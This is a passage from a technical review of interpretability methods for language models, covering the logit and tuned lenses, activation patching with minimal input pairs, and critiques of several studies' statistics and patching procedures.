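Suppose that u₁ − u₂, the vector that separates "Paris" from "Warsaw", has length 1, and that the difference between the states lies exactly along it. The logit gap then differs by 9.05 between the runs, and the odds differ by a factor of e^9.05, or about 8,500. If the two states lie symmetrically around an even choice, the odds are 92 to 1 for "Paris" in one run and for "Warsaw" in the other, even though the runs would count as the same under a similarity cut-off of 0.95.

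If the difference is instead orthogonal to every difference between two rows of U, all logits change by the same amount. This doesn't affect the softmax output, so the two decoded predictions are identical. Exact orthogonality is rare because the row differences for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens usually span all 4,096 dimensions. But a difference that is almost orthogonal to the directions separating the most probable tokens will leave the prediction almost unchanged.

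A difference of length 9.05 in a random direction typically has a component of 9.05/64, or 0.14, along any given direction, which would change the odds between "Paris" and "Warsaw" by about 15%. Even at a cosine of 0.5, where the states are 64 apart, a random difference would typically change the logit gap by about 1, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. So a pair with a cosine of 0.5 may have closer predictions than a pair with a cosine of 0.99.

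The factor of 8,500 depends on the assumed length of u₁ − u₂. It would be 92 with a length of 0.5 and about 73 million with a length of 2. Learned gains also change the length and direction of the difference. Still, the example shows that a high cosine doesn't imply similar predictions. The study of ambiguous words by Scott and colleagues takes its title from this combination of high cosine and different predictions.

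The logit lens measures only the part of a difference that the unembedding matrix U maps to different logits. Later layers may use the rest to produce different predictions, so identical decoded predictions at layer 10 don't mean that the model has lost the distinction.

### "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?"

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, used the lens to study a well-known mistake, saying that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made this mistake in all 1,000 runs with a question-and-answer format, and answered correctly in all 1,000 runs with a simpler format that ended in "Answer:". The runs used temperature 0, at which a model always picks its most probable token, so repeating them adds little to a single run of each prompt.

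The decoded predictions showed similar uncertainty in both formats until layer 25 of 32. There, the top token in the simple format was "9", with a probability of 22.2%. In the question-and-answer format it was "both", with 36.5%, and "9" had only 0.3%. (A figure caption in the same paper gives 58.5% rather than 22.2% for the simple format.)

The rise of "9" shows only that the model is about to output a number, because 9.8 and 9.11 both begin with that token. Sandoval interprets the rise as a commitment to the correct answer, 9.8, but one would have to decode the position after the decimal point to see which number the model favours.

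The split at layer 25 could cause the error or just be the first place where it becomes visible. To find out, Sandoval copied internal activations from the correct run into the failing one. Copying whole layers between 20 and 30 produced gibberish. Copying only the attention block's output at layer 10 corrected the answer in all 1,000 runs, but doing the same at layer 9 or 11 did not correct it. Copying in the opposite direction at layer 10 made the simple format fail. If this result holds, the decisive step comes 15 layers before the decoded predictions diverge.

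Sandoval also compared the two runs with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into a short list of active features. Of 20 features per run, the two formats shared only 2 at layer 7, but 16 at layer 10 and 12 at layer 25. By this measure, the runs differed most at layer 7, 18 layers before the lens showed a split.

The failed transplants are poor evidence about layer 25. The two formats have different numbers of tokens, and Sandoval copied activations by position without aligning the words, which could explain the gibberish. With properly matched prompts, copying every hidden state at a layer would reproduce the source run's next token exactly. The prompt labels are also inconsistent. In the main text, the "Q:" and "A:" format is the one that always fails, but in the appendix it is the one that always works.

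The repair may not generalise either. Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers. The question-and-answer format produced an error on two, and the repair worked on one. Copying any eight of layer 10's 16 even-numbered attention heads was reportedly enough for the repair, while odd-numbered heads never worked. Nothing in the architecture gives even-numbered heads a special role, so this claim needs independent replication.

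### Counting repeated words

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) uses a pair that is much closer to minimal. The prompt asks how often "apple" appears in a list. One list contains "apple" ten times, and the other has "banana" in place of the fifth "apple", so the correct answers are 10 and 9. Llama-3.2-3B incorrectly answers "14" and "8", respectively.

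At the last token, the decoded predictions for the two lists are the same through layer 21 of 28. At layer 22, "14" becomes the top token for the list with ten apples, while the other list still decodes to something that isn't a number. Neither list decoded to a number before layer 22, so their earlier agreement doesn't show that the model had the same provisional answer for both.

The prediction also kept changing after layer 22. When Venkatesh ranked only number tokens for the list of ten apples, the correct answer, "10", was in first place after layers 24 and 25. The feed-forward block of layer 26 then put "14" back in first place, where it stayed as the final answer. That answer had first appeared at the top at layer 11 but disappeared at layer 12. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these tools for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at an earlier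 one.

To test whether the hidden states contained the count, Venkatesh trained linear probes, regression models that predict the number of repetitions from the last token's hidden state. In Llama-3.2-3B, the probes explained more than 99% of the variance through the early and middle layers and 93% at the last layer. The count could therefore be recovered even at layers where the lens decoded no number. Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly but fails to pass it on to the output.

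The probes don't quite support that conclusion for this pair. They use 13 prompts with between 3 and 15 repetitions. Longer lists always had higher counts, so a probe could succeed by measuring the length of the prompt. Such a probe would return 10 for both the list of ten apples and the list with a banana, because they have the same length. Running the trained probes on the banana list would show whether they measure the number of apples or the number of words.

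Venkatesh also intervened on the feed-forward block of layer 26, replacing its output with its average over lists of ten different words. For ten apples, the answer changed from "14" to "11", so the block contributes to the error, but removing its usual output isn't enough to correct the count. Separating the apples with commas instead of spaces does produce the right answer, although that edit shouldn't affect the count.

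### Bias in early layers and the tuned lens

The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but less well on many later models. Belrose and colleagues found in 2023 that it gave few plausible predictions for BLOOM, GPT-Neo and OPT-125M. They also measured its bias by comparing the decoded probabilities, averaged over many texts, with the model's final probabilities, averaged the same way. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The same measure was only 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, a model 75 times larger.

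One source of this bias is that the lens sets the outputs of all later layers to zero. If those outputs normally shift the hidden state in a particular direction, leaving them out biases every decoded prediction the same way. The format of hidden states also changes with depth. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an early layer that stores positional information in directions orthogonal to the unembedding matrix, so the lens can't decode it.

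Comparing two runs removes some of the lens's bias. If the lens adds 2 to the logit of "Paris" in both runs, each logit gap is wrong by 2, but the difference between the gaps is correct. The top token can still be wrong in both runs, which is another reason to prefer the logit gap over the top-token rule.

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. It adds a learned correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix A and a vector b:

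tuned lens logits at layer l = U · Norm[A(l) h(i, l) + b(l)]

Training adjusts A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final predictions and the decoded ones, while the model stays fixed. The resulting predictions were less biased than the logit lens's and closer to the final output.

The top-token rule tends to detect a difference too early with the logit lens, because of noise, but may detect it too late with a tuned lens, because common words hide a difference lower in the ranking. In Gupta and colleagues' main analysis, which used tuned lenses, more than 75% of the top tokens in the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most frequent in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Across their models, later layers replaced roughly 60% to 80% of the early top tokens. Both runs of a minimal pair would therefore often decode to the same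 common word, such as "the", in early layers.

Gupta and colleagues interpret these common words as early guesses by the model. But a lens trained to match the final prediction would tend to return common words when the hidden state contains little information about the next token. To check for this, they trained a lens in which "the" had a thousandth of its normal influence on the training loss. "The" remained the second most frequent top token in early layers, which supports their interpretation.

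They also compared the tuned lens with an intervention. They copied hidden states from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question and recorded the depth at which the model began to answer "positive" or "negative" instead of a letter. The tuned lens predicted this depth well in three of the four models. It failed in Llama3-8B, partly because "neutral", which wasn't one of the options, kept appearing among the top tokens.

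Recent studies disagree on whether the tuned lens is worth the extra training. In an exploratory test with 100 prompts, *Surrogate Fidelity* found no sign that using the tuned lens made a significant difference to the results. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, the logit lens and the tuned lens agreed at least 99.2% of the time on whether a hidden state favoured the correct answer. Both studies involved a choice between a few answers, where the exact ranking of the whole vocabulary matters less.

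The tuned lens seems less suitable for finding intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, reports that it tends to skip ahead to the final output. It does so because it is trained to predict the final output from every layer. In Merullo and colleagues' example, where GPT-2 Medium decoded to "Poland" one layer before "Warsaw", a tuned lens might decode to "Warsaw" at both layers and hide the intermediate step.

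But the tuned lens doesn't always imitate the final output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested it on sequences from an artificial process with known next-token probabilities. Predictions decoded from intermediate layers were closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output. Later layers had made the prediction worse, as in the apple-counting example.

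If the logit lens fails to decode an answer, that is weak evidence that the answer is absent. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and lets the model express its content. At middle layers, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of reasoning steps. In nearly all the other cases, only Patchscopes recovered the correct answer. Two runs with the same logit lens prediction may therefore differ in ways another method could detect.

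The Claude study proposes another alternative, the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change to a layer's hidden state affects the final-layer states at the current and later positions, and averages this effect over 1,000 prompts. The resulting matrix is used to translate the hidden state before decoding it. The output was still noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the network. The blog post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that, in GPT-2's early layers, the lens's best settings ranked the target token at a median of about 400, roughly 100 times worse than the logit lens. *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers* describes a modified version that produces fewer incoherent tokens in early layers.

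Researchers should decide which layers to include before comparing a pair of inputs, whichever lens they use. For example, they can decode a separate set of prompts and start at the first layer where the correct answer reliably ranks above alternatives of the same kind, such as other capital cities when the answer is a capital.

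## Testing cause by swapping hidden states: activation patching

The hidden states of two runs can differ at some layer, and decode to different capitals, without the difference affecting the answer. Activation patching tests for an effect directly by copying a hidden state from one run into the other.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a procedure with three runs. For the running pair they are:

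1. The source run. Give the model "The capital of France is" and store its hidden states.
2. The target run. Give it "The capital of Poland is" and record the logits.
3. The patched run. Give it the Polish prompt again, but at one layer and position replace the hidden state with the stored French one. The later layers compute from the replaced state. Record the logits again.

Repeating the third run for every layer and position produces a map of where the copied state matters. The usual score uses the logit gap from the previous section, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Warsaw":

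recovery = (patched gap − target gap) / (source gap − target gap)

Suppose the gap is +3 in the source run, −2 in the target run and +1 after patching. Then recovery is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6, so the patch moved the model 60% of the way from its Polish answer to its French one. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the source run's full gap.

In this example, the preferred answer changes when the gap passes zero, at a recovery of 0.4. Counting changed answers would treat a recovery of 0.39 as a failure and 0.41 as a success. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*) therefore recommend continuous measures for exploratory work, and trust the logit gap most.

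The gap can also mislead, because a patch that disrupts the computation and leaves "Paris" and "Warsaw" equally likely gives a gap of 0, and so a recovery of 0.4, even if it carries no information about France. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's log probability, which shows whether the patch made "Paris" more likely or only made "Warsaw" less likely.

The score is also unstable when the source and target gaps are nearly equal, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using only pairs where the edit changes the model's top prediction. It also sets negative scores to zero, which hides any patch that pushes the model further from the source answer.

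### Why patching and similarity peak at different depths

The effects of patching at the first and last layers don't vary between models. Replacing the embedding of "Poland" with that of "France" turns the target prompt into the source prompt, so recovery is 1. Patching that position after the last layer has no effect, because no later layer uses it. At "is", the two prompts start with identical vectors, so patching the embedding changes nothing, while patching after the last layer copies the source prompt's prediction and gives a recovery of 1.

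Between these extremes, the scores depend on when the country's name moves to "is". Here are invented numbers for a 12-layer model in which most of the transfer happens in layers 6 to 8:

| After layer | Cosine between the "is" states | Recovery, country patched | Recovery, "is" patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
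| 12 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Patching the hidden state at the country works best while the states at "is" are still almost the same, because the patch removes the difference before it spreads to later tokens. By layer 8, the information has already spread, and patching the country is too late to remove it. Recovery from patching the country falls as the divergence at "is" grows, with a rank correlation of −1. The two results are consistent because divergence and recovery measure different stages of the same process.

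Patching both positions at the same layer would give a recovery of 1 in every row. The first three positions never differed, so nothing from the Polish run would remain for later layers to use. This is why Rios-Sialer and colleagues call patching at all positions uninformative for the residual stream, and patch only the last token before the model's choice.

According to Curth and colleagues, if a patch at the edited word still works in the middle layers, either the information hasn't yet moved to later tokens or a later layer will copy it directly from that word to the final token. They add that if a patch at the final token works before the last layer, everything that matters about the edit has already reached that token, and no later layer brings in conflicting information.

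They studied short family stories. In one, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth. The prompt ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model has to supply "daughter". They replaced one relation in the story and restored its hidden state layer by layer. The longer the chain of relations, the earlier the models generally began to combine information across tokens. Each setting had at most 30 examples, because every example requires a separate run for each layer and position.

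*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) locates a similar transfer in a Llama model that adds numbers to days, months and hours. The number to be added reaches the last token at layer 15. Patching the starting day at its own position stops working after layer 17, which suggests that an attention head in layer 18 copies the day to the last token. Patching at the last token can't isolate the day, because the number arrives there first and a whole-state patch copies both. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) describes the same pattern in distilled DeepSeek R1 models. The effect of patching a decisive word in the model's reasoning fades at about the layers where patching the answer tokens starts to work.

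### Restoring an answer or breaking it

When typing errors have damaged one of the inputs, the direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying clean states into the damaged run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call "denoising", tests whether a clean state is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying damaged states into the clean run, which they call "noising", tests whether the replaced clean state is necessary for that answer.

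Suppose the right answer needs two components, A and B, and the typing errors disable both. Restoring A alone doesn't bring back the right answer because B still fails, so denoising one component at a time finds neither. Noising finds both, since damaging either one breaks the answer. If either component is enough on its own, denoising finds both and noising finds neither.

Models can also compensate for an intervention. Some have backup attention heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so a noising experiment would have shown only about 30% of the original component's contribution.

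A failed patch is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. Patching a whole hidden state is less prone to this problem than patching one attention head, because the state contains the output of every earlier component at that position, but it leaves the other positions unchanged.

### Changed names and reworded numbers

Han and colleagues used patching to investigate why models fail on school mathematics problems after a harmless rewording. Of their 677 pairs, 341 swap names and 336 reword numbers. A pair counts as flipped if the model solves the original problem but not the reworded one.

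They first applied the logit lens to every pair and recorded the first layer at which the top tokens differed. They then calculated a Cascading Amplification Index. Write JSD for the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two decoded predictions, l₀ for the first layer where the top tokens differ and L for the last layer:

index = (number of steps from l₀ to L at which JSD rises) / (L − l₀)

If the divergence at five successive layers is 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, it rises at three of four steps, so the index is 0.75. The size of the rises does not affect the index.

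| Result | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean first layer with different top tokens, flipped pairs | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| The same, pairs that did not flip | 11.6 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| Amplification index, flipped pairs | 0.616 | 0.548 | 0.500 |
| Amplification index, stable pairs | 0.545 | 0.511 | 0.472 |
| AUC of the first layer | 0.579 | 0.540 | 0.605 |
| AUC of the amplification index | 0.679 | 0.593 | 0.560 |
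| Failures recovered by patching | 3/60 | 43/60 | 0/60 |
| Failures recovered by zeroing a feed-forward block | 21/60 | 46/60 | 29/60 |

Flipped pairs separated about two layers earlier in all three models. But the AUC, the probability that a measure ranks a random flipped pair above a random stable one, shows how much the groups overlap. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best result here is 0.679. (The paper's effect sizes for the first layer would imply AUCs of 0.73 for Llama-3 and 0.70 for Qwen, which contradicts the values in the table. For Mistral the two agree.)

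The index also includes the last layers, which gives it an advantage that a real forecast wouldn't have. Han and colleagues say they analysed the position of the answer token. If the answers differ, the final predictions at that position must differ too, so divergence that rises towards the end is partly a measure of the failure it is meant to predict. In Mistral, the divergence of flipped pairs was about 1.7 times that of stable pairs at layer 4 and 9.9 times at the last layer, and the earlier figure is more informative.

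The patching experiment copied hidden states from the original problem into the reworded one, layer by layer, for the first 60 flipped pairs for each model. This recovered 43 of the failures in Llama-3, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen. The paper concludes that Llama-3's failures are localised, Mistral's are distributed over many layers, and Qwen's are "entangled" across layers and components.

Han and colleagues tested this classification by adding a correction vector to the models' hidden states, which fixed 12.2% of Llama-3's failures, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. The order fits their prediction, but each of the three categories contains only one model. Chance would also produce a difference as large as the one between Llama-3 (27 of 222) and Qwen (14 of 195) about one time in eleven if the true rates were equal.

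### Typing errors and the identity patch

In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues compare three ways of identifying the layer responsible for a failure. They measure where input errors, such as typos and homophones, change the hidden states most, where patching restores the answer, and where a small trained addition to the model can repair the damage.

The pooled cosine distance between clean and corrupted inputs divides the models into two groups. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the divergence starts high, and 21% to 60% of it disappears by the last layer. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it starts low and grows with depth. Almost none of the initial divergence disappears in these models, except with homophones, where 35% to 40% does.

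Divergence builds up more across the layers in larger models. In Qwen2.5, the ratio of average divergence in the deepest third of the layers to that in the shallowest third was 1.59 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.90 for 7 billion and 4.10 for 14 billion. In two Llama models, the ratio was 2.08 for 1 billion parameters and 5.29 for 8 billion. The divergences are based on raw cosines of pooled states, so part of the increase could come from a changing baseline or from the errors' effects reaching more tokens.

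With three further types of typing error, Llama-3 diverged more than Phi-3.5 at the last layer (0.066 to 0.105, against 0.016 to 0.023) but failed less often. Llama-3 still solved 87% to 90% of the problems it had solved without the errors, while Phi-3.5 solved only 60% to 72% of its own.

For patching, Labiosa and colleagues added two controls that Han and colleagues don't report. An identity patch copies the clean states at every layer and shows the most that patching could recover. A random patch copies noise and shows how many failures disappear after any disturbance. They treated a model's patching results as confirmed only if the identity patch recovered at least 80% of its failures:

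| Model | Recovered by the identity patch | Passes the 80% gate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85% | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | no |
| Mistral-7B | at most 65% | no |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | no |

Patching a single layer worked best at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama-3. Across layers, patching success correlated negatively with divergence (rank correlation −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama-3). Labiosa and colleagues conclude that restoring representations does not help at the layers where they change most.

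They report p-values below 0.001 for both correlations, but note that neighbouring layers are so alike that each model provides only about 3 to 5 independent observations. With four independent points, even a perfect negative rank correlation arises by chance one time in 24, or one time in 12 if a perfect positive one would also have counted. The p-values are therefore unreliable. Any two quantities that move in opposite directions with depth will also have a strongly negative correlation, as in the invented table above, whether or not one affects the other.

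For Phi-3.5, the sign of the correlation is puzzling. Labiosa and colleagues describe both its divergence and its patching recovery as highest in the early layers, which should give a positive correlation. A spike in a single layer, followed by a slow rise, could explain the discrepancy, because one layer has little influence on a rank correlation. The values at each layer would show whether this happened.

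Their repair experiment used LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. They trained adapters on corrupted problems in windows of four or five layers and measured the change in accuracy on corrupted inputs, in percentage points:

| Model | Layers 0–4 | Layers 5–9 | Worst window in the main sweep | Deepest window | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
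| Phi-3.5 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −5.3 (layers 10–14) | +0.2 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.6 | −4.0 | −7.8 (layers 8–11) | +0.3 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −2.5 | −6.4 | −6.4 (layers 5–9) | +1.1 | −9.9 |

The adapters hardly helped anywhere, and adapting every layer did the most harm. Labiosa and colleagues' explanation is that a patch supplies the exact clean state for each input, while an adapter has to apply one learned rule to all inputs, including clean ones, and its changes in an early layer affect every later layer. Consistent with this, the disturbance on clean inputs began at the adapted window, continued to the end of the network, and was largest for the earliest windows.

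The explanation is plausible, but the results don't support the stronger claim that the layers identified by patching are the worst places for an adapter. In Phi-3.5, patching worked best at layers 1 to 8, but adapters lost only about one point there, and the worst window came later. When Labiosa and colleagues retrained the adapters, Llama-3 also lost 12.2 points at layers 10 to 14, although patching had identified layer 1. Most of the damage disappeared in a multiple-choice test.

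### Distributed failures or unreliable patching?

The identity patch gives a reason to doubt the contrast between models that Han and colleagues found. Both studies used the same instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but successive versions of Mistral-7B. Han and colleagues recovered most failures in Llama-3, which passes the gate, and almost none in Mistral and Qwen, which fail it.

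If two inputs line up token for token, copying every state at every layer reproduces the clean run exactly. This identity patch should therefore recover 100% of failures, however widely the model spreads the damage over its layers. A result of 67% means something is wrong with the procedure, such as misaligned tokens. Typing errors often change how a word splits into tokens, and replacing "$5" with "5 dollars" can too. Software may also handle inputs of unequal length badly. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score text, copies states position by position up to the end of the shorter input, so every state copied after an inserted token would belong to the wrong word.

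Han and colleagues' formula replaces the hidden states at "diverging token positions", which could mean the positions where the tokens differ or those where the hidden states differ. Under the first reading, patching the embeddings would turn the reworded problem back into the original, and patching after the first layer should come close. Under the second, the patch removes every difference at that layer. Either way, if the tokens line up and the sweep includes the earliest layers, patching at least one early layer should recover nearly every failure in every model. A recovery of 0 out of 60 is therefore hard to explain by distributed failures. This is an inference from the architecture, and running an identity patch on the same 60 problems would test it.

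Han and colleagues suggest that errors in Mistral and Qwen travel through redundant pathways. This could explain why restoring one attention head fails, since the model would need every pathway restored to answer correctly. Redundancy doesn't explain why replacing whole hidden states at all affected positions should fail, because that restores all the pathways at once.

The ablation results support the same conclusion. Setting the output of a single feed-forward block to zero recovered 29 of Qwen's 60 failures, while patching in clean states recovered none. Some of those 29 recoveries may be due to chance, because a failure counted as recovered if zeroing worked at any of Qwen's 28 layers. If any disturbance had an independent 2% chance of restoring the right answer at each layer, about 43% of failures would count as recovered. A random patch would have measured this chance. In the 14-billion-parameter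 Qwen model, random patching recovered 20.5% of failures.

The gate doesn't fully explain the result either, because an identity recovery of 67% in Qwen is far from zero and the two studies used different edits. Still, unreliable patching seems a more likely explanation than failures spread so widely that no clean state can repair them. The figures for Mistral and Qwen shouldn't count as evidence about how those models fail until someone repeats the experiments with an identity patch, a random patch and a check that the tokens match.

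Labiosa and colleagues' finding that early layers matter most may have a technical cause too. A model that writes a long solution stores the keys and values computed from the prompt at every layer, so that later tokens can attend to them. Suppose a patch replaces all the prompt's states after layer 24 of 32. The first new token is correct because it depends only on the patched states. But the next token also passes through layers 1 to 24, where it attends to stored keys and values computed from the prompt with typing errors. A patch after layer 1 leaves only layer 1's keys and values uncorrected. Early patches would therefore work better on long answers even if the model processed typing errors equally at all depths.

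Labiosa and colleagues don't state which positions they patched or how they treated the stored keys and values, so this too is an inference. Their results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fit it. Recovery peaked at 82.1% at layer 23 and was lowest at the last layer, where a patch to the prompt can change only the first new token. Recovery there was 26.2%, hardly better than with the random patch. If the effect is real, it could produce much of the negative correlation in Llama-3, where divergence rises with depth.

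The figures of 82.1% and 26.2% correspond to 69 and 22 of 84 pairs, which Labiosa and colleagues describe only as pairs whose clean version the model solved. If the model also solved some of the corrupted versions without the patch, those pairs had no failure to recover, and a low score at a late layer may partly reflect the patch turning correct answers into wrong ones.

Single-token answers avoid most of these problems. Curth and colleagues keep the number of tokens fixed and measure one prediction, so no later token can attend to uncorrected states. This makes their results easier to interpret, but the results don't show how a model goes wrong over a long solution.

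### Unnatural hidden states

Even with perfectly matched tokens, a patch can combine individually natural hidden states in a way that no ordinary input does. In the running pair, a patch at the country's position after layer 7 puts a hidden state for France alongside a state at "is" that already contains information about Poland. If the model then behaves oddly, that behaviour may be weak evidence of how it processes either prompt.

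Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, analyse a related problem, in which the patched vector itself is unnatural. Suppose all natural states lie in a circle of radius r centred at the origin, and two of them are (r, 0) and (0, r). Replacing the second coordinate of (r, 0) with that of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that swapping coordinates can produce unnatural states for nearly every shape, except boxes aligned with the axes. Studies that patch only some dimensions are exposed to this problem, while copying the whole vector avoids it at the patched position.

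An unnatural state can be harmless. If a layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, the result doesn't change, because W(h + v) = Wh. More generally, Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural states harmless if it lies in the behavioural null space, the set of changes that don't affect the output of the computation under study. Even then, a claim about individual steps inside that computation could be wrong.

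Other departures are what they call pernicious, because they activate a pathway that is silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with two classes, A and B, and four inputs. One of its units computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The class A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the class B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit returns 0 for all four, so it plays no part in the network's normal decisions. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit returns 0.5. The network now answers A, but only because this unit is active. The patch therefore appears to confirm the researcher's hypothesis about how the network recognises class A, even though it works through a different mechanism.

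A patch can also have effects that a given test misses. In an extended version of the network, the patched state produces class A in some contexts, but in others it produces a third class, C, which the network would never normally choose there. Ruling out such dormant effects would require testing every context, which is impossible in practice.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term called the Counterfactual Latent loss when training methods that learn which directions to patch. It penalises patched states for their distance from the average of natural states that already have the properties the patch is meant to create. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight reduced the departure from natural states without making the interventions less accurate. In a synthetic task, a modified version of the loss reduced a measure of this departure from 0.032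 to 0.007.

The loss reduces all departures without targeting the pernicious ones, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) repeats. It also doesn't apply to the simple patching described here, because copying a whole hidden state between two prompts involves no learned directions to train.

Minimal pairs also help because both runs start from ordinary text. The main alternative creates the damaged run by adding random noise to the embeddings. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with replacing a word by a similar one, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in patching effects around layer 16, two to five times higher than the peak with replaced words. They suspect noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, and recommend replacing words.

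Some researchers check whether their patched states look natural. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patched and unpatched states in Gemma 3 had cosines above 0.99 and differed in length by at most 10%, and concludes that the patched states lay well within natural variation. But 95% of natural pairs at the same positions had a cosine of at least 0.997, so a cosine of 0.991 between a patched and an unpatched state would be unusual. Because natural states are already so similar, raw cosine is barely useful for distinguishing them from unnatural ones. Subtracting the mean or standardising each dimension before computing the cosine would make the test stricter.

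## At what depth separation has been measured

Published studies have found separation at depths ranging from the first layers of a network to the last. The four studies in this section compare word senses, reformatted program code, and sentences that share their wording but differ in meaning. They also record hidden states at different positions and score them differently, so we can't compare their layer numbers without knowing what each study measured.

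### Word senses

Scott and colleagues followed ambiguous words through GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). The words were either homonyms, such as "bark", whose meanings are unrelated, or what they call concept-drift polysemes, such as "mouse", where a newer meaning grew out of an older one. After screening, 156 to 167 homonym pairs and 86 to 94 polyseme pairs remained for each model.

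They recorded the hidden state at the ambiguous word in both sentences and computed the cosine distance between the two states at every layer. They also decoded each state with the logit lens and computed the KL divergence between the two predictions. The results for homonyms, averaged over early, middle and late layers, were:

| Model | Layer groups | Cosine distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
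| GPT-2 Small | 0–3, 4–8, 9–11 | 0.069, 0.215, 0.167 | 2.08, 10.70, 16.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0–6, 7–16, 17–27 | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 0.14, 0.46, 0.82 (ranks) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0–14, 15–48, 49–63 | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 0.14, 0.53, 0.89 (ranks) |

The GPT-2 figures are means and the others are medians. For Llama and Qwen, the divergences are ranks scaled from 0 to 1, because some raw values were infinite. The results for polysemes were almost identical, with distances of 0.064, 0.188 and 0.153 in GPT-2.

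Scott and colleagues conclude that the two senses are furthest apart in the middle layers and then move partly back together, while the predictions keep diverging. The averages don't support their stronger claim that the predictions differ most exactly where the hidden states differ least. Compared with the distance in the early layers, the distance in the late layers is 2.4 times as large in GPT-2, slightly larger in Qwen, and equal in Llama. Qwen's distance also rises again at the last layer, to 0.50.

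Qwen's "middle" group covers more than half of its layers, so the peak could be anywhere between about a quarter and three quarters of the way through the network. The researchers also set the boundaries between groups after looking at their early results.

#### Which position, and which pairs?

Many of the pairs are not minimal. "The car trunk holds luggage" and "The tree trunk grows tall" differ in only one word up to "trunk", but "She wrote a letter to her friend overseas" and "The letter A appears three times in this sentence" share almost no words except "letter", so the distance at "letter" reflects the different sentences as well as the different senses of the word.

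In a few pairs, the words that settle the meaning come after the ambiguous word. For example, the list for all three models includes "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". The causal mask makes the states at "pen" identical in every layer, so the next-token predictions there are identical too. The screening kept only pairs whose next-token predictions had a KL divergence above 0.5, so it must have compared this pair at a later position. If the curves were measured at the ambiguous word, as the method description states, such pairs contribute a distance of zero at every layer. They are too few to change the averages much, but the screening's use of a later position leaves some doubt about which position the curves show.

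A control in Llama compares the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distances were 0.11, 0.22 and 0.19 in the early, middle and late layers, far below those for homonyms. Scott and colleagues conclude that word order alone can't explain the separation of homonyms, which seems right. But the control curve has the same shape as the homonym curve. It falls by 15% from the middle to the late layers, compared with 12% for homonyms, so the late fall is not specific to word senses.

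The control sentences also reuse the same words, while most of the homonym sentences don't. A fairer control would compare the states of an unambiguous word, such as "apple", in two unrelated sentences. If those states were also about 0.5 apart, ambiguity would not explain most of the distance measured for the homonyms.

#### Does the late fall survive a correction?

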